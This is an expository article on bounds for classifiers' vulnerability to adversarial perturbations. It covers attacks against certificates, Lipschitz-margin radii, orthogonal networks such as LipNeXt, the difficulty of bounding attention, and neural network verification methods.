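# Bounds on how vulnerable a classifier is to adversarial perturbation, and how they are tested

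## What a bound on adversarial vulnerability states

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or an e-mail, to one of a fixed list of classes. Many classifiers that do well on ordinary test data give a different answer when someone changes the input very slightly in a well-chosen direction. The change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the changed input is called an adversarial example. The problem first came up in spam filtering, where senders altered messages to get past the filter. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the systematic study of the problem to two groups. Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade trained support vector machines and neural networks, and Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same fragility in deep image classifiers, where the changes can be too small for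 a person to see.

The natural measure of how vulnerable a classifier is on a single input is the size of the smallest change to that input that alters its answer. Nobody can compute this size exactly for a large neural network, so most published figures are bounds or estimates.

### Scores, norms and the adversarial distance

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel). It computes a score for each of K classes, f₁(x) to f_K(x), and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. A perturbation δ is a list of d numbers added to x.

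A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The ℓ2 norm is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit may alter every pixel, each by at most that limit. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker may make, as measured by a chosen norm, so a value of ε is meaningful only if the norm is given.

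The adversarial distance of x is the size of the smallest δ for which the classifier gives different answers on x and x + δ. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) calls it the robustness of the classifier at a point, *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) calls it the minimum adversarial distortion, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) calls it the local robust radius. Definitions also differ in substance. Some papers count any changed answer as adversarial and others count only a wrong one, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes. The two definitions agree when the classifier gets the original input right and the perturbation doesn't change the input's true class.

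### The linear case, where everything is exact

A classifier with two features and two classes, A and B, can use a single score, such as f(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂, that represents A's score minus B's. It predicts A when f is positive and B when f is negative, and the absolute value of f is the margin. The input (1, 0.5) scores 3 − 2 = 1, so the classifier predicts A. The boundary between the two predictions is the line where f = 0.

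In ℓ2, the shortest path from a point to a straight line is perpendicular to the line, which here means parallel to the weight vector w = (3, −4). A step of length t in the direction opposite to w lowers the score by 5t, because w has length √(9 + 16) = 5. The score starts at 1, so it reaches 0 at a distance of 1/5 = 0.2. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the general formula for this step as −f(x)w/‖w‖₂². Here the step is (−0.12, 0.16) and leads to the point (0.88, 0.66), where the score is 2.64 − 2.64 = 0. The classes tie at that point, and any longer step in the same direction changes the predicted class.

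In ℓ∞ the attacker may change each feature by up to ε. Lowering x₁ and raising x₂ by ε each reduces the score the most, by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. The distance is therefore 1/7, about 0.143.

The divisors 5 and 7 are the ℓ2 norm and the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) of the weight vector w. Each is the dual norm of w for its type of perturbation, meaning the largest drop in score that a perturbation of size one can cause. For perturbations in ℓp the dual is ℓq, with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ2 is its own dual and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1. The distance to a linear boundary is |f(x)| divided by the dual norm of w, and the lowest score an attacker can force with budget ε is 1 − 5ε in ℓ2 or 1 − 7ε in ℓ∞.

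The choice of norm matters far more when there are many features. Zhao points out that small changes to many coordinates can reinforce one another. Suppose a linear classifier gives each of an image's 10,000 pixels a weight of 0.01. The weights have an ℓ2 norm of 1 and an ℓ1 norm of 100, so an input with score 1 is at distance 1 from the boundary in ℓ2 but only 0.01 in ℓ∞.

The margin alone does not determine the distance to the decision boundary. Multiplying both weights in the small example by ten raises the margin from 1 to 10 but leaves the boundary where it was. With more than two classes, the class with the second-highest score is also not always the closest. For linear scores, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, give the distance as the smallest value, over all rival classes j, of (f_c − f_j)/‖w_c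 − w_j‖_q, where c is the predicted class. For example, a rival 1 point behind with a divisor of 5 is at distance 0.2, while a rival 2 points behind with a divisor of 20 is at distance 0.1, so a smaller perturbation can reach the second rival.

A neural network has no single weight vector, so its gradient, the list of rates at which the score changes with each input number, replaces w, but only near the point where it is computed. For example, suppose that changing one feature by t gives a score of 1 − t − 2t². At t = 0 the score is 1 and the slope has size 1, so the linear formula predicts a distance of 1. The score actually reaches zero at t = 0.5, because it falls faster as t grows. Curvature in the other direction can make the formula underestimate the distance.

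A guarantee must use the steepest slope anywhere in a region, called the score's Lipschitz constant there (with several features, the largest dual norm of the gradient). In this example, the slope never exceeds 5 for changes of up to 1 in either direction, so the score cannot lose its 1 point within a distance of 0.2. Changes of up to 0.2 are therefore provably safe, though this bound is well below the actual limit of 0.5.

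### Below and above

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to some size changes the answer for a given input. That size, the certified radius, is a lower bound on the adversarial distance. An attack is a procedure that searches for a perturbation that does change the answer, and the size of any it finds is an upper bound on the distance. In the one-feature example, an attacker who tries t = 0.6 gets a score of −0.32, which changes the answer. The certified radius is 0.2, so the distance is between 0.2 and 0.6.

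Anyone can verify a successful attack by running the classifier on the changed input and measuring the change. A certificate covers infinitely many inputs, so it needs a mathematical argument. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, formulate the task as minimizing the true class's score minus a rival's over all perturbations within a fixed budget ε. If the minimum is positive for every rival, no permitted perturbation can succeed. A positive lower bound on each minimum is also enough, and most practical certificates rely on one.

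Evaluations usually report results as shares of a test set. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget ε. At ε = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy. Certified accuracy at ε is the share that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still labels correctly under the particular attacks tested.

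The three have a fixed order. If a correctly classified input has a valid certificate at ε, then no permitted perturbation changes its answer, so it counts towards robust accuracy. If no permitted perturbation changes its answer, then neither do the ones that the attacks happened to try, so it counts towards accuracy under attack. Hence, at every ε:

**certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack**

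Five invented test inputs show how this works out.

| Input | Classified correctly | Certified radius | Adversarial distance | Smallest successful perturbation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| B | yes | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | yes | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| D | yes | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| E | no | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

At ε = 0.2, only A is certified, A and C are robust, and A, C and D survive the attacks, so certified accuracy is 20%, robust accuracy is 40% and accuracy under attack is 60%. In a real evaluation the adversarial distances are unknown, so only the 20% and 60% figures can be reported. Part of the gap between them comes from C, which is robust although the certificate is too weak to show it, and part comes from D, where the attacks missed a small perturbation. The two reported figures are not enough to separate these causes.

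Published results commonly give the outer pair. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for instance, reports the share of inputs that a verification program proves safe and the share that AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, fails to break. It states that the second share can never be smaller than the first. If it were, then a certificate was invalid, an attack exceeded the allowed perturbation, or the two shares were not comparable.

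The order holds only for the same classifier, inputs, norm and budget, and only if both shares are computed over the same total. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack with an ℓ2 certificate at the same numerical budget. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can have an ℓ2 length of ε√d, which is 28ε for an image of 28 by 28 pixels, so the certificate doesn't necessarily cover the attack. The paper also computes the share of inputs that survive the attack over only those classified correctly at the start, but the certified share over all inputs. In the table above, that change of total alone would raise 60% to 75%. The paper acknowledges both mismatches and therefore calls the comparison a consistency check.

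### What can refute a bound, and what cannot

A deterministic certificate covers every perturbation within its radius, so one counterexample refutes it. The counterexample must lie within that radius, measured in the stated norm. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence that claims robustness to ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.5. An adversarial example found under a different limit may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute that claim.

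Some certificates hold only with high probability. In the definition that Li and colleagues use, a probabilistic method may wrongly certify a vulnerable input with a small probability α. With α at 0.1%, a run over 10,000 vulnerable inputs could produce around ten false certificates without contradicting the method's guarantee. A single counterexample is therefore weak evidence against the guarantee, and a test has to measure how often false certificates occur.

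A failed attack proves nothing about the perturbations it did not try. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) defines surviving an attack to mean only that nobody has found an adversarial example yet. Trying more perturbations at random helps little. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. Directed search does much better, but its results depend on the search used. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared a new attack with a strong standard one on the same classifier of handwritten digits, and the two upper bounds on robust accuracy differed by over 22%. Failed attacks count as evidence when the attacker was competent and tried hard, and *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a way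 to check whether an attack was strong enough to support the claim based on it.

### Sound, tight, stable, correct

A certification method is sound if no input has an adversarial example within the radius the method certifies for it. The largest radius a sound method can return for an input is therefore that input's adversarial distance, and a method is tight if its radii come close to that distance. A method that returns a radius of zero for every input is sound but useless. For the linear classifier above, the formula gives the adversarial distance exactly.

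When a method fails to certify an input, as Li and colleagues observe, either the input is vulnerable or the method is too loose to show that it is safe. A complete method fails only on vulnerable inputs, but the underlying problem is NP-complete for common networks, and exact answers are out of reach at the sizes people use. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out that published certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier as well as the classifier. It can drop merely because someone trained the network against one kind of bound and then checked it with another, so a low certified accuracy doesn't show that the classifier is vulnerable.

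A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. If a classifier is confidently wrong about an input, Brau and colleagues note, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Input E in the table has the largest certified radius of the five, but it is misclassified, so it adds nothing to any of the accuracies. In the extreme case, a program answers "cat" to everything. No perturbation changes its answer, so its adversarial distance is infinite everywhere, but its accuracy is just the share of cats in the test set. Robust accuracy therefore counts an input only if the answer is both correct and stable. Even then, the proof covers only the inputs it was run on, which Carlini and colleagues regard as a key limitation because users care about future inputs.

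### Four views of what to trust

Researchers disagree about which kind of figure deserves the most weight. Hein and Andriushchenko consider formal guarantees absolutely necessary for classifiers in safety-critical systems, because a guarantee holds against every method of attack. Weng and colleagues prefer to estimate the lower bound from sampled gradients. Their estimate is not a proof, but it can be computed on large networks without relying on any attack. Others derive limits from the data rather than from an individual classifier. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024), for example, derives a limit from the errors that no classifier can avoid. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but the best defences without proofs often appeared far more robust, so most of their advice concerns attacks that are adapted to the defence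 and made as strong as possible.

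## Proving a safe radius from the margin and the Lipschitz constant

Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern that motivates requiring a proof of robustness. Researchers propose a defence and show that it withstands the known attacks, and then someone weakens it with a stronger or better-tuned attack. Adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from adversarial examples generated during training, did not solve this problem because, as Hein and Andriushchenko point out, an attacker can construct new adversarial examples for the finished classifier. Adversarial training is meant to minimize the worst loss within the perturbation budget, but the attack used in training finds a loss that is at most the worst one, so the procedure minimizes only a lower bound on the worst loss.

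A valid proof of a safe radius holds against any later attack. On this view, the smallest perturbation known to succeed is not a bound on vulnerability, because a better attack may find a smaller one.

The simplest proof needs two numbers, the margin and the Lipschitz constant. The classifier computes the margin whenever it makes a prediction, so if the constant is already known, certifying a prediction takes no more computation than making it.

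### From the margin to a radius

Suppose that the whole list of scores has Lipschitz constant L in ℓ2. A perturbation δ then moves the list by some amount Δ whose length is at most L‖δ‖₂. The lead of the predicted class c over a rival j changes by Δ_c − Δ_j. For a given length of Δ, the lead shrinks the most when the movement falls equally on these two scores, so that c loses ‖Δ‖₂/√2 and j gains ‖Δ‖₂/√2. The lead then shrinks by √2‖Δ‖₂, which is at most √2·L‖δ‖₂. No rival can catch up as long as this is less than the margin M, so the prediction holds for every perturbation with

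**‖δ‖₂ < M / (√2·L)**

With scores of 3, 2 and 0.5 and L = 1, the margin is 1 and the certified radius is about 0.71. With L = 10 it is about 0.07. Only the factor √2 changes in other norms. In ℓ∞ it becomes 2, because the predicted class's score can fall by L‖δ‖∞ while another class's score rises by the same amount.

The margin alone does not determine the safe radius, which also depends on the Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues plot how the margin falls around one CIFAR-10 image (a small colour photograph from a standard ten-class dataset) for two networks. In an ordinary 56-layer network, the margin starts at 10.2 and falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. In a network with Lipschitz constant 1, it falls far more slowly, and the formula certifies a radius of about 0.24.

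The factor √2 allows for the worst possible split of a change between two scores, which may never occur. A sharper proof divides the lead over each class j by the Lipschitz constant of the score difference f_c − f_j. For a linear classifier, this recovers the exact distance from the previous section.

Hein and Andriushchenko make the argument local by using the largest dual norm that the gradient of f_c − f_j reaches within a ball of radius R around x. They presented the result in 2017 as the first formal guarantee specific to an individual input. While the perturbation stays in the ball, the lead over j cannot shrink faster than this largest norm allows. Dividing the lead by the norm gives a radius for each rival class j, and the certified radius is the smallest of these, or R if R is smaller. The cap at R is necessary because the gradient may be steeper outside the ball.

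The proof works for any R, so we can choose the R that gives the largest radius. For the one-feature score 1 − t − 2t² from the previous section, the slope has size at most 1 + 4R within distance R of the starting point. Taking R = 1 gives a radius of 1/5 = 0.2, as before. Taking R = 0.1 gives 1/1.4, or about 0.71, but the proven radius cannot exceed R, so it is only 0.1. The best choice sets R equal to 1/(1 + 4R), which gives a radius of about 0.39. This closes most of the gap between 0.2 and the true distance of 0.5.

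Hein and Andriushchenko also trained classifiers with a penalty on the gradients of score differences. The penalty increased both the certified radii and the size of the perturbations that attacks needed.

The proof holds only if the Lipschitz constant it uses is at least as large as the true one. An overestimate only shrinks the certified radius, but an underestimate can certify a radius that isn't safe. Weng and colleagues sample gradients and can miss the steepest point, so their method gives an estimate, not a proof.

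### Multiplying the layers

A deep network is a chain of simple functions, and the product of their Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. If one layer magnifies differences by at most a and the next by at most b, the two together magnify them by at most ab. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant in ℓ2 is the spectral norm of W, which is its largest singular value. This is the greatest length to which W can stretch a vector of length 1. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has constant 1.

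Szegedy and colleagues used this reasoning in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper that reported adversarial examples in deep image classifiers. They computed the spectral norm of each fully connected and convolutional layer as a conservative measure of the network's instability, and suggested penalizing these norms during training. The upper bounds they found were too large to rule out adversarial examples, but large upper bounds don't prove that a network is fragile.

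The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Take a layer that multiplies two features by 1 and 10, or diag(1, 10), followed by a layer that multiplies them by 10 and 1, or diag(10, 1). Each has spectral norm 10, so the product bound is 100. But the first feature grows by 1 × 10 and the second by 10 × 1, so the two layers together magnify every input by 10. The certified radius is therefore ten times smaller than the one the true constant would give. The product is exact only when the direction in which one layer stretches most is also the direction in which the next one does, and here the two directions are perpendicular.

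Errors in the constants of single layers also multiply across layers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) corrects two constants that earlier papers had given as 1. The exact values are 1/4 for the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, and 1/2 for softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Using 1 instead of 1/4 still gives a valid bound, but over ten sigmoid layers it inflates that bound by a factor of about a million.

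### Computing a tighter constant

One remedy is to find a smaller valid constant for the same network. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so practical methods compute upper bounds that consider the layers jointly. LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the fact that common activation functions have slopes between 0 and 1. It combines this condition for every neuron with all the weight matrices in a single matrix inequality containing an unknown number F. Whenever the inequality holds, the network's constant is at most √(1/F), so a solver looks for the largest F that satisfies it. This optimization problem is a semidefinite program, which solvers handle reliably at small sizes but which takes a great deal of computation for deep networks.

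*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) splits the large problem into one small problem per layer, so the computation grows only linearly with depth. It also restricts the bound to a ball around an input. For each neuron, it computes the range of values that can reach the neuron from inside the ball and uses that range to narrow the neuron's possible slopes. A ReLU neuron that receives only positive values has a slope of 1 throughout the ball, and one that receives only negative values has a slope of 0.

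For one 30-layer network, the product bound was about 3 × 10¹⁰, while the gradient at the centre of the ball had a norm of 0.0015. As Xu and Sivaranjani shrank the ball, the bounds from their more accurate variants fell to about this norm. No valid bound can be lower, so theirs were nearly exact for small balls. The product bound and the gradient norm are not directly comparable, though, because the product bound covers every possible input and the gradient only one point. The network also had just five inputs and random weights.

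Xu and Sivaranjani's test on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) is more informative about certificates. The network had three hidden layers of 128 neurons, a test accuracy of at least 98% and a product bound of 236. With that bound, even a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.03. The local bounds gave certified radii 6.14 times larger on average, but this was measured at only 20 sampled points on a very small network. Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional and residual networks, the usual designs for images, to future work.

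A tighter estimate of the Lipschitz constant also cannot move the decision boundary. The ordinary network in Brau and colleagues' plot changes its prediction at a distance of about 0.07 from the image, so no valid method could certify a larger radius for that image without changing the network.

### Building a network whose constant is 1

The other remedy is to choose layers that never magnify differences. If every layer has constant 1, so does the whole chain, and the certified radius is M/√2.

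Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm achieves this, but the bound is still loose. In the two-layer example, the normalized matrices are diag(0.1, 1) and diag(1, 0.1). The product bound is 1, but the two layers together shrink every input by a factor of ten, so the certified radius is still ten times too small.

Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity matrix, as it is for rotations and reflections. For any two inputs x and y, the squared length of W(x − y) is (x − y)ᵀWᵀW(x − y), which equals the squared length of x − y. W therefore preserves distances, and all its singular values are 1. A chain of such matrices also preserves distances, so the product bound is exact.

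Activation functions can still make the output change less than the Lipschitz bound allows. ReLU turns all negative numbers into zero, which erases the differences between them. These networks often instead use functions that sort pairs of values or take absolute values, which keep the length of the gradient at 1.

Fixing the Lipschitz constant at 1 does not by itself limit which decision boundaries a classifier can have. For two classes and any boundary, the signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, has constant 1. A classifier that used this distance as its score would have a certified radius equal to its adversarial distance on every input. Real networks only approximate such functions. Brau and colleagues report proofs that some constrained architectures can approximate any function with constant 1, but these proofs cover only a single output, and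 they know of none for multi-class classifiers, which have many outputs.

Designers enforce orthogonality at three different places: in the training loss, inside the layers or in the optimizer.

Orthogonality can be enforced through the loss by adding a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix, where W is a layer's weight matrix. Cisse and colleagues did this in 2017 with Parseval networks. The penalty is easy to add to existing training code, but it competes with the classification loss, so the matrices end up only close to orthogonal. A certificate for such a network therefore still requires a valid bound on the trained network's Lipschitz constant.

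When the constraint is enforced inside the layers, training adjusts a free matrix θ, and a fixed formula turns it into the orthogonal matrix that the layer uses. One formula is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. For a 2 × 2 matrix, θ − θᵀ contains a single free number, and its exponential is the rotation by that angle, so the result is orthogonal whatever value training gives the number. Most published designs work this way. They evaluate the formula for every layer at each training step, which takes a lot of computation, and convolutions often need a further transformation into the frequency domain.

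The optimizer can enforce orthogonality by starting from orthogonal matrices and taking only steps that keep them orthogonal. An ordinary gradient step would leave the set of orthogonal matrices, as a straight step from a point on a sphere leaves the sphere. The optimizer therefore keeps only the part of the gradient tangent to the set and moves along the set in that direction.

### Training for large margins

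A network with Lipschitz constant 1 can still have margins close to zero, which makes its certified radii valid but too small to be useful. Training must therefore enlarge the margins. Certifying an input at radius ε requires the correct class's score to exceed every other score by more than √2·ε. This required margin is about 0.2 at ε = 36/255, the smallest radius that papers on these networks usually report, and about 1.41 at ε = 1.

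The most direct loss penalizes the network only for falling short of this target. A smoother alternative subtracts a fixed offset from the correct class's score before computing the usual classification loss, so the correct class has to outscore the others by at least the offset. GloRo, a method Leino and colleagues published in 2021, adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε. The predicted class scores higher than the extra class exactly when the input has a certificate at ε, so ordinary classification training also trains for certification.

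Since the network can't enlarge all its margins at once, the choice of loss also affects which inputs get large ones. A recent loss, introduced with a network called BRONet, reduces the reward for inputs whose margins already exceed the target, so that training concentrates on the others. Training for a larger radius usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, as the state of the art for ℓ2 certificates. The strongest published case for Lipschitz networks is *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). LipNeXt models have up to two billion parameters, whereas earlier Lipschitz networks mostly had at most 32 million and gained little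 from growing larger.

LipNeXt uses the optimizer to keep its matrices orthogonal. Each optimizer step is so small that the first few terms of a series can replace the compute-intensive matrix exponential. The approximation errors accumulate, so the training program resets every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each pass through the data. The certificate still assumes a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, so rounding errors are a concern.

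LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

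The table gives the largest models' results in percent. All radii are measured in the ℓ2 norm, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are harder sets of small images, and ImageNet is the standard large set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset and model size | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
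|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 256 million parameters | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10 with generated images, 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
| CIFAR-100, 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 | – |
| CIFAR-100 with generated images, 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 | – |
| ImageNet, 2 billion, trained for 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
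| ImageNet, 2 billion, trained for 1 | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a perturbation of ℓ2 length 36/255 spread evenly over them changes each by about two thirds of a level on the 0–255 brightness scale. The two ImageNet results come from separate models, and the one trained for the larger radius is 16 percentage points less accurate on unperturbed images.

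How much LipNeXt improves on earlier networks depends on the comparison. At ε = 1 on ImageNet, it certifies 22.4% of images, against 14.2% for LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz network with 51 million parameters. At 36/255, Hu and colleagues claim an improvement of 3 points, but their own results include a version of BRONet, trained with additional generated images, that reaches 40.7%. LipNeXt leads that version by 0.5 points; it uses no generated images but has more than twenty times as many parameters. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10 without generated images, an older one called AOL certifies 49.0% at 108/255, more than any LipNeXt model, though its ordinary accuracy is only 71.6%.

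Hu and colleagues argue that certification can now benefit from scale as other areas of machine learning have. Their experiments on 400 ImageNet classes support this for width. Making the layers four times wider raised certified accuracy at ε = 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, while going from 64 to 128 layers left it almost unchanged, at 26.9% and 26.8%. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, moving from 64 to 256 million parameters raised ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. More training data does raise certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, though slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5%.

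### Why attention does not fit

LipNeXt borrows from the design of transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image models, but leaves out their central component, attention. An attention layer takes a list of vectors called tokens and outputs, for each token, a weighted average over all the tokens. The weights come from applying softmax to products between tokens. The layer's Lipschitz constant is hard to bound because the layer multiplies the input by itself. Softmax doesn't cause this difficulty, since *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows that its constant is only 1/2 in every ℓp norm.

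An example with two tokens that are single numbers, a and b, shows that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. If all the learned weights are 1, the output for the first token is an average of a and b, weighted in proportion to e^(a·a) and e^(a·b). At a = 0 the two tokens count equally, so the output is b/2, and its slope with respect to a is 1/2 + b²/4. This slope is 25.5 for b = 10 and about 2,500 for b = 100. With b = 10, raising a from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 5 to about 7.3. The slope grows without limit as b increases, so no finite L holds for all inputs, and the formula M/(√2·L) cannot be applied.

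A finite constant does exist if the inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this restriction matters little in practice, because real inputs are always bounded. A finite constant is enough for many theorems, but a certificate also needs the constant to be small. If twelve layers each had a constant of 25.5, multiplying them would give a bound above 10¹⁶.

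Several groups have changed the attention mechanism. One approach replaces the products between tokens with negative squared distances, which gives a finite constant, but the bound worsens as the number of tokens grows. LipsFormer, a 2023 image model, replaces every component of the transformer with a Lipschitz version. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) constructs attention layers with constant 1 on a bounded set of inputs, but only for changes to the token being processed while the surrounding tokens stay fixed. For changes to the surrounding tokens, the constant is finite but depends on the set of inputs. An attacker who alters an image can change all the tokens at once, so the constant of 1 alone would not certify the prediction.

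Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. For now, the low-compute certificate from a global Lipschitz constant is therefore unavailable for standard transformers, including today's large language models. Local bounds and randomized smoothing, which treats the network as a black box, remain possible in principle.

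## Proving a safe radius by bounding or solving the whole network

A radius certified from a global Lipschitz constant can be much smaller than the true safe radius when the network is steep only at some distance from the input. Suppose a two-class classifier has one feature x and the score 1 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.9). At x = 0 the score is 1. The slope has size 10 once x passes 0.9, so the Lipschitz constant is 10 and the certified radius is 0.1. But the neuron outputs zero for every x up to 0.9, and the score reaches zero only at x = 1, so the true safe radius is 1. Bounding the neuron's input near x = 0 is enough to prove this radius.

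Neural network verification applies this idea to whole networks. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network, one input and a budget ε, and tries to prove that no permitted perturbation changes the answer. It uses the network's weights and the region around that input, so it needs no special architecture. Some verifiers also produce a counterexample when the proof is impossible, which a Lipschitz certificate never does. The drawback is the computation required, since the verifier has to repeat the work for every input.

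Most of this research uses the ℓ∞ norm, for which the permitted inputs form a box that is easy to pass through a network.

### Intervals

For example, a network might have two hidden neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the score 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). If the input is x = 0 and the perturbation budget is 1, a perturbation can move x anywhere in [−1, 1]. The two neurons' outputs add up to |x|, which is at most 1, so the score never falls below 0.5 and the input is safe.

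Interval propagation computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. Here x lies in [−1, 1], and so does −x. ReLU turns each of these ranges into [0, 1]. The sum of the two neurons then lies in [0, 2], so the score is at least 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. Since this bound is negative, it does not prove that the score stays positive.

The bound is loose because the intervals do not record that both neurons depend on the same x. The first neuron outputs 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1, but the interval calculation allows both to output 1 at once. In a deep network, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and widens them further. But calculating the intervals takes little more computation than running the network twice.

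### Linear bounds

Linear relaxation keeps track of the dependence on x. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines instead of two constants. If a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the graph of ReLU lies below the line that joins its two endpoints:

**ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)**

With l = −1 and u = 1, this line is (z + 1)/2. The first neuron is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 and the second at most (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel, so these bounds add up to 1. The score is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which proves the input safe and is also the true minimum.

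Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays below ReLU, so every such slope gives a valid lower bound, but some bounds are tighter than others. In this network, using slopes 1 and 0 for the two neurons bounds their sum below by x, which can be as low as −1. With equal slopes, the two terms cancel and the bound is 0, the true minimum of the sum. The α-CROWN method searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, and it can stop at any time because every slope it tries is valid.

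In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the score. It writes the score as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, then replaces each neuron with its lower line if its weight is positive and its upper line if its weight is negative. This gives a linear function of the previous layer's outputs. Repeating the step for each earlier layer gives a linear function of the input that is never higher than the network's score. The minimum of this function over the box is its value at the original input minus ε times the ℓ1 norm of its weights, which is the exact formula for linear classifiers from the first section.

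The error comes only from undecided ReLUs, whose inputs can be either positive or negative within the box, because the others are linear there. For an undecided ReLU with input range [l, u], the upper line is furthest from the true function at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l), or 0.5 for the range [−1, 1]. Increasing ε loosens the bounds because it makes more neurons undecided and widens their input ranges.

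### Solving the problem exactly

Choosing better slopes is not always enough to prove that an input is safe. Suppose the score is 0.6 − ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), again for x in [−1, 1]. Its true minimum is 0.1, at x = 0.5, so the input is safe. The best linear bounds replace ReLU(x) with (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(x − 0.5) with (x − 0.5)/4. They give a minimum of −0.15, so no choice of slope can prove that the input is safe.

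Interval propagation and linear relaxation are incomplete methods, meaning that a negative bound doesn't show whether a counterexample exists. Given enough time, a complete method always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. There are three main kinds of complete method.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, the first use of satisfiability solving for this problem on a notable scale. The solver gives each neuron one variable for its input and one for its output. It then looks for values that satisfy the network's equations, keep the input in the box and make another class score higher than the original one. If no such values exist, the input is safe. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints. It lets some neurons temporarily violate the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and considers a neuron's "on" and "off" cases separately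 only when repairs keep failing.

Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake wrote the same problem as a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable a is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and four inequalities then force the output y to equal ReLU(z):

**y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)**

When a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities give y = z, and when a = 0, the first and third give y = 0. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the largest possible y is u(z − l)/(u − l), the same upper line as before. Allowing fractional values of a therefore turns the exact problem into the linear relaxation. A neuron whose input z cannot change sign needs no variable a, so tight ranges for z make the program smaller as well as more accurate.

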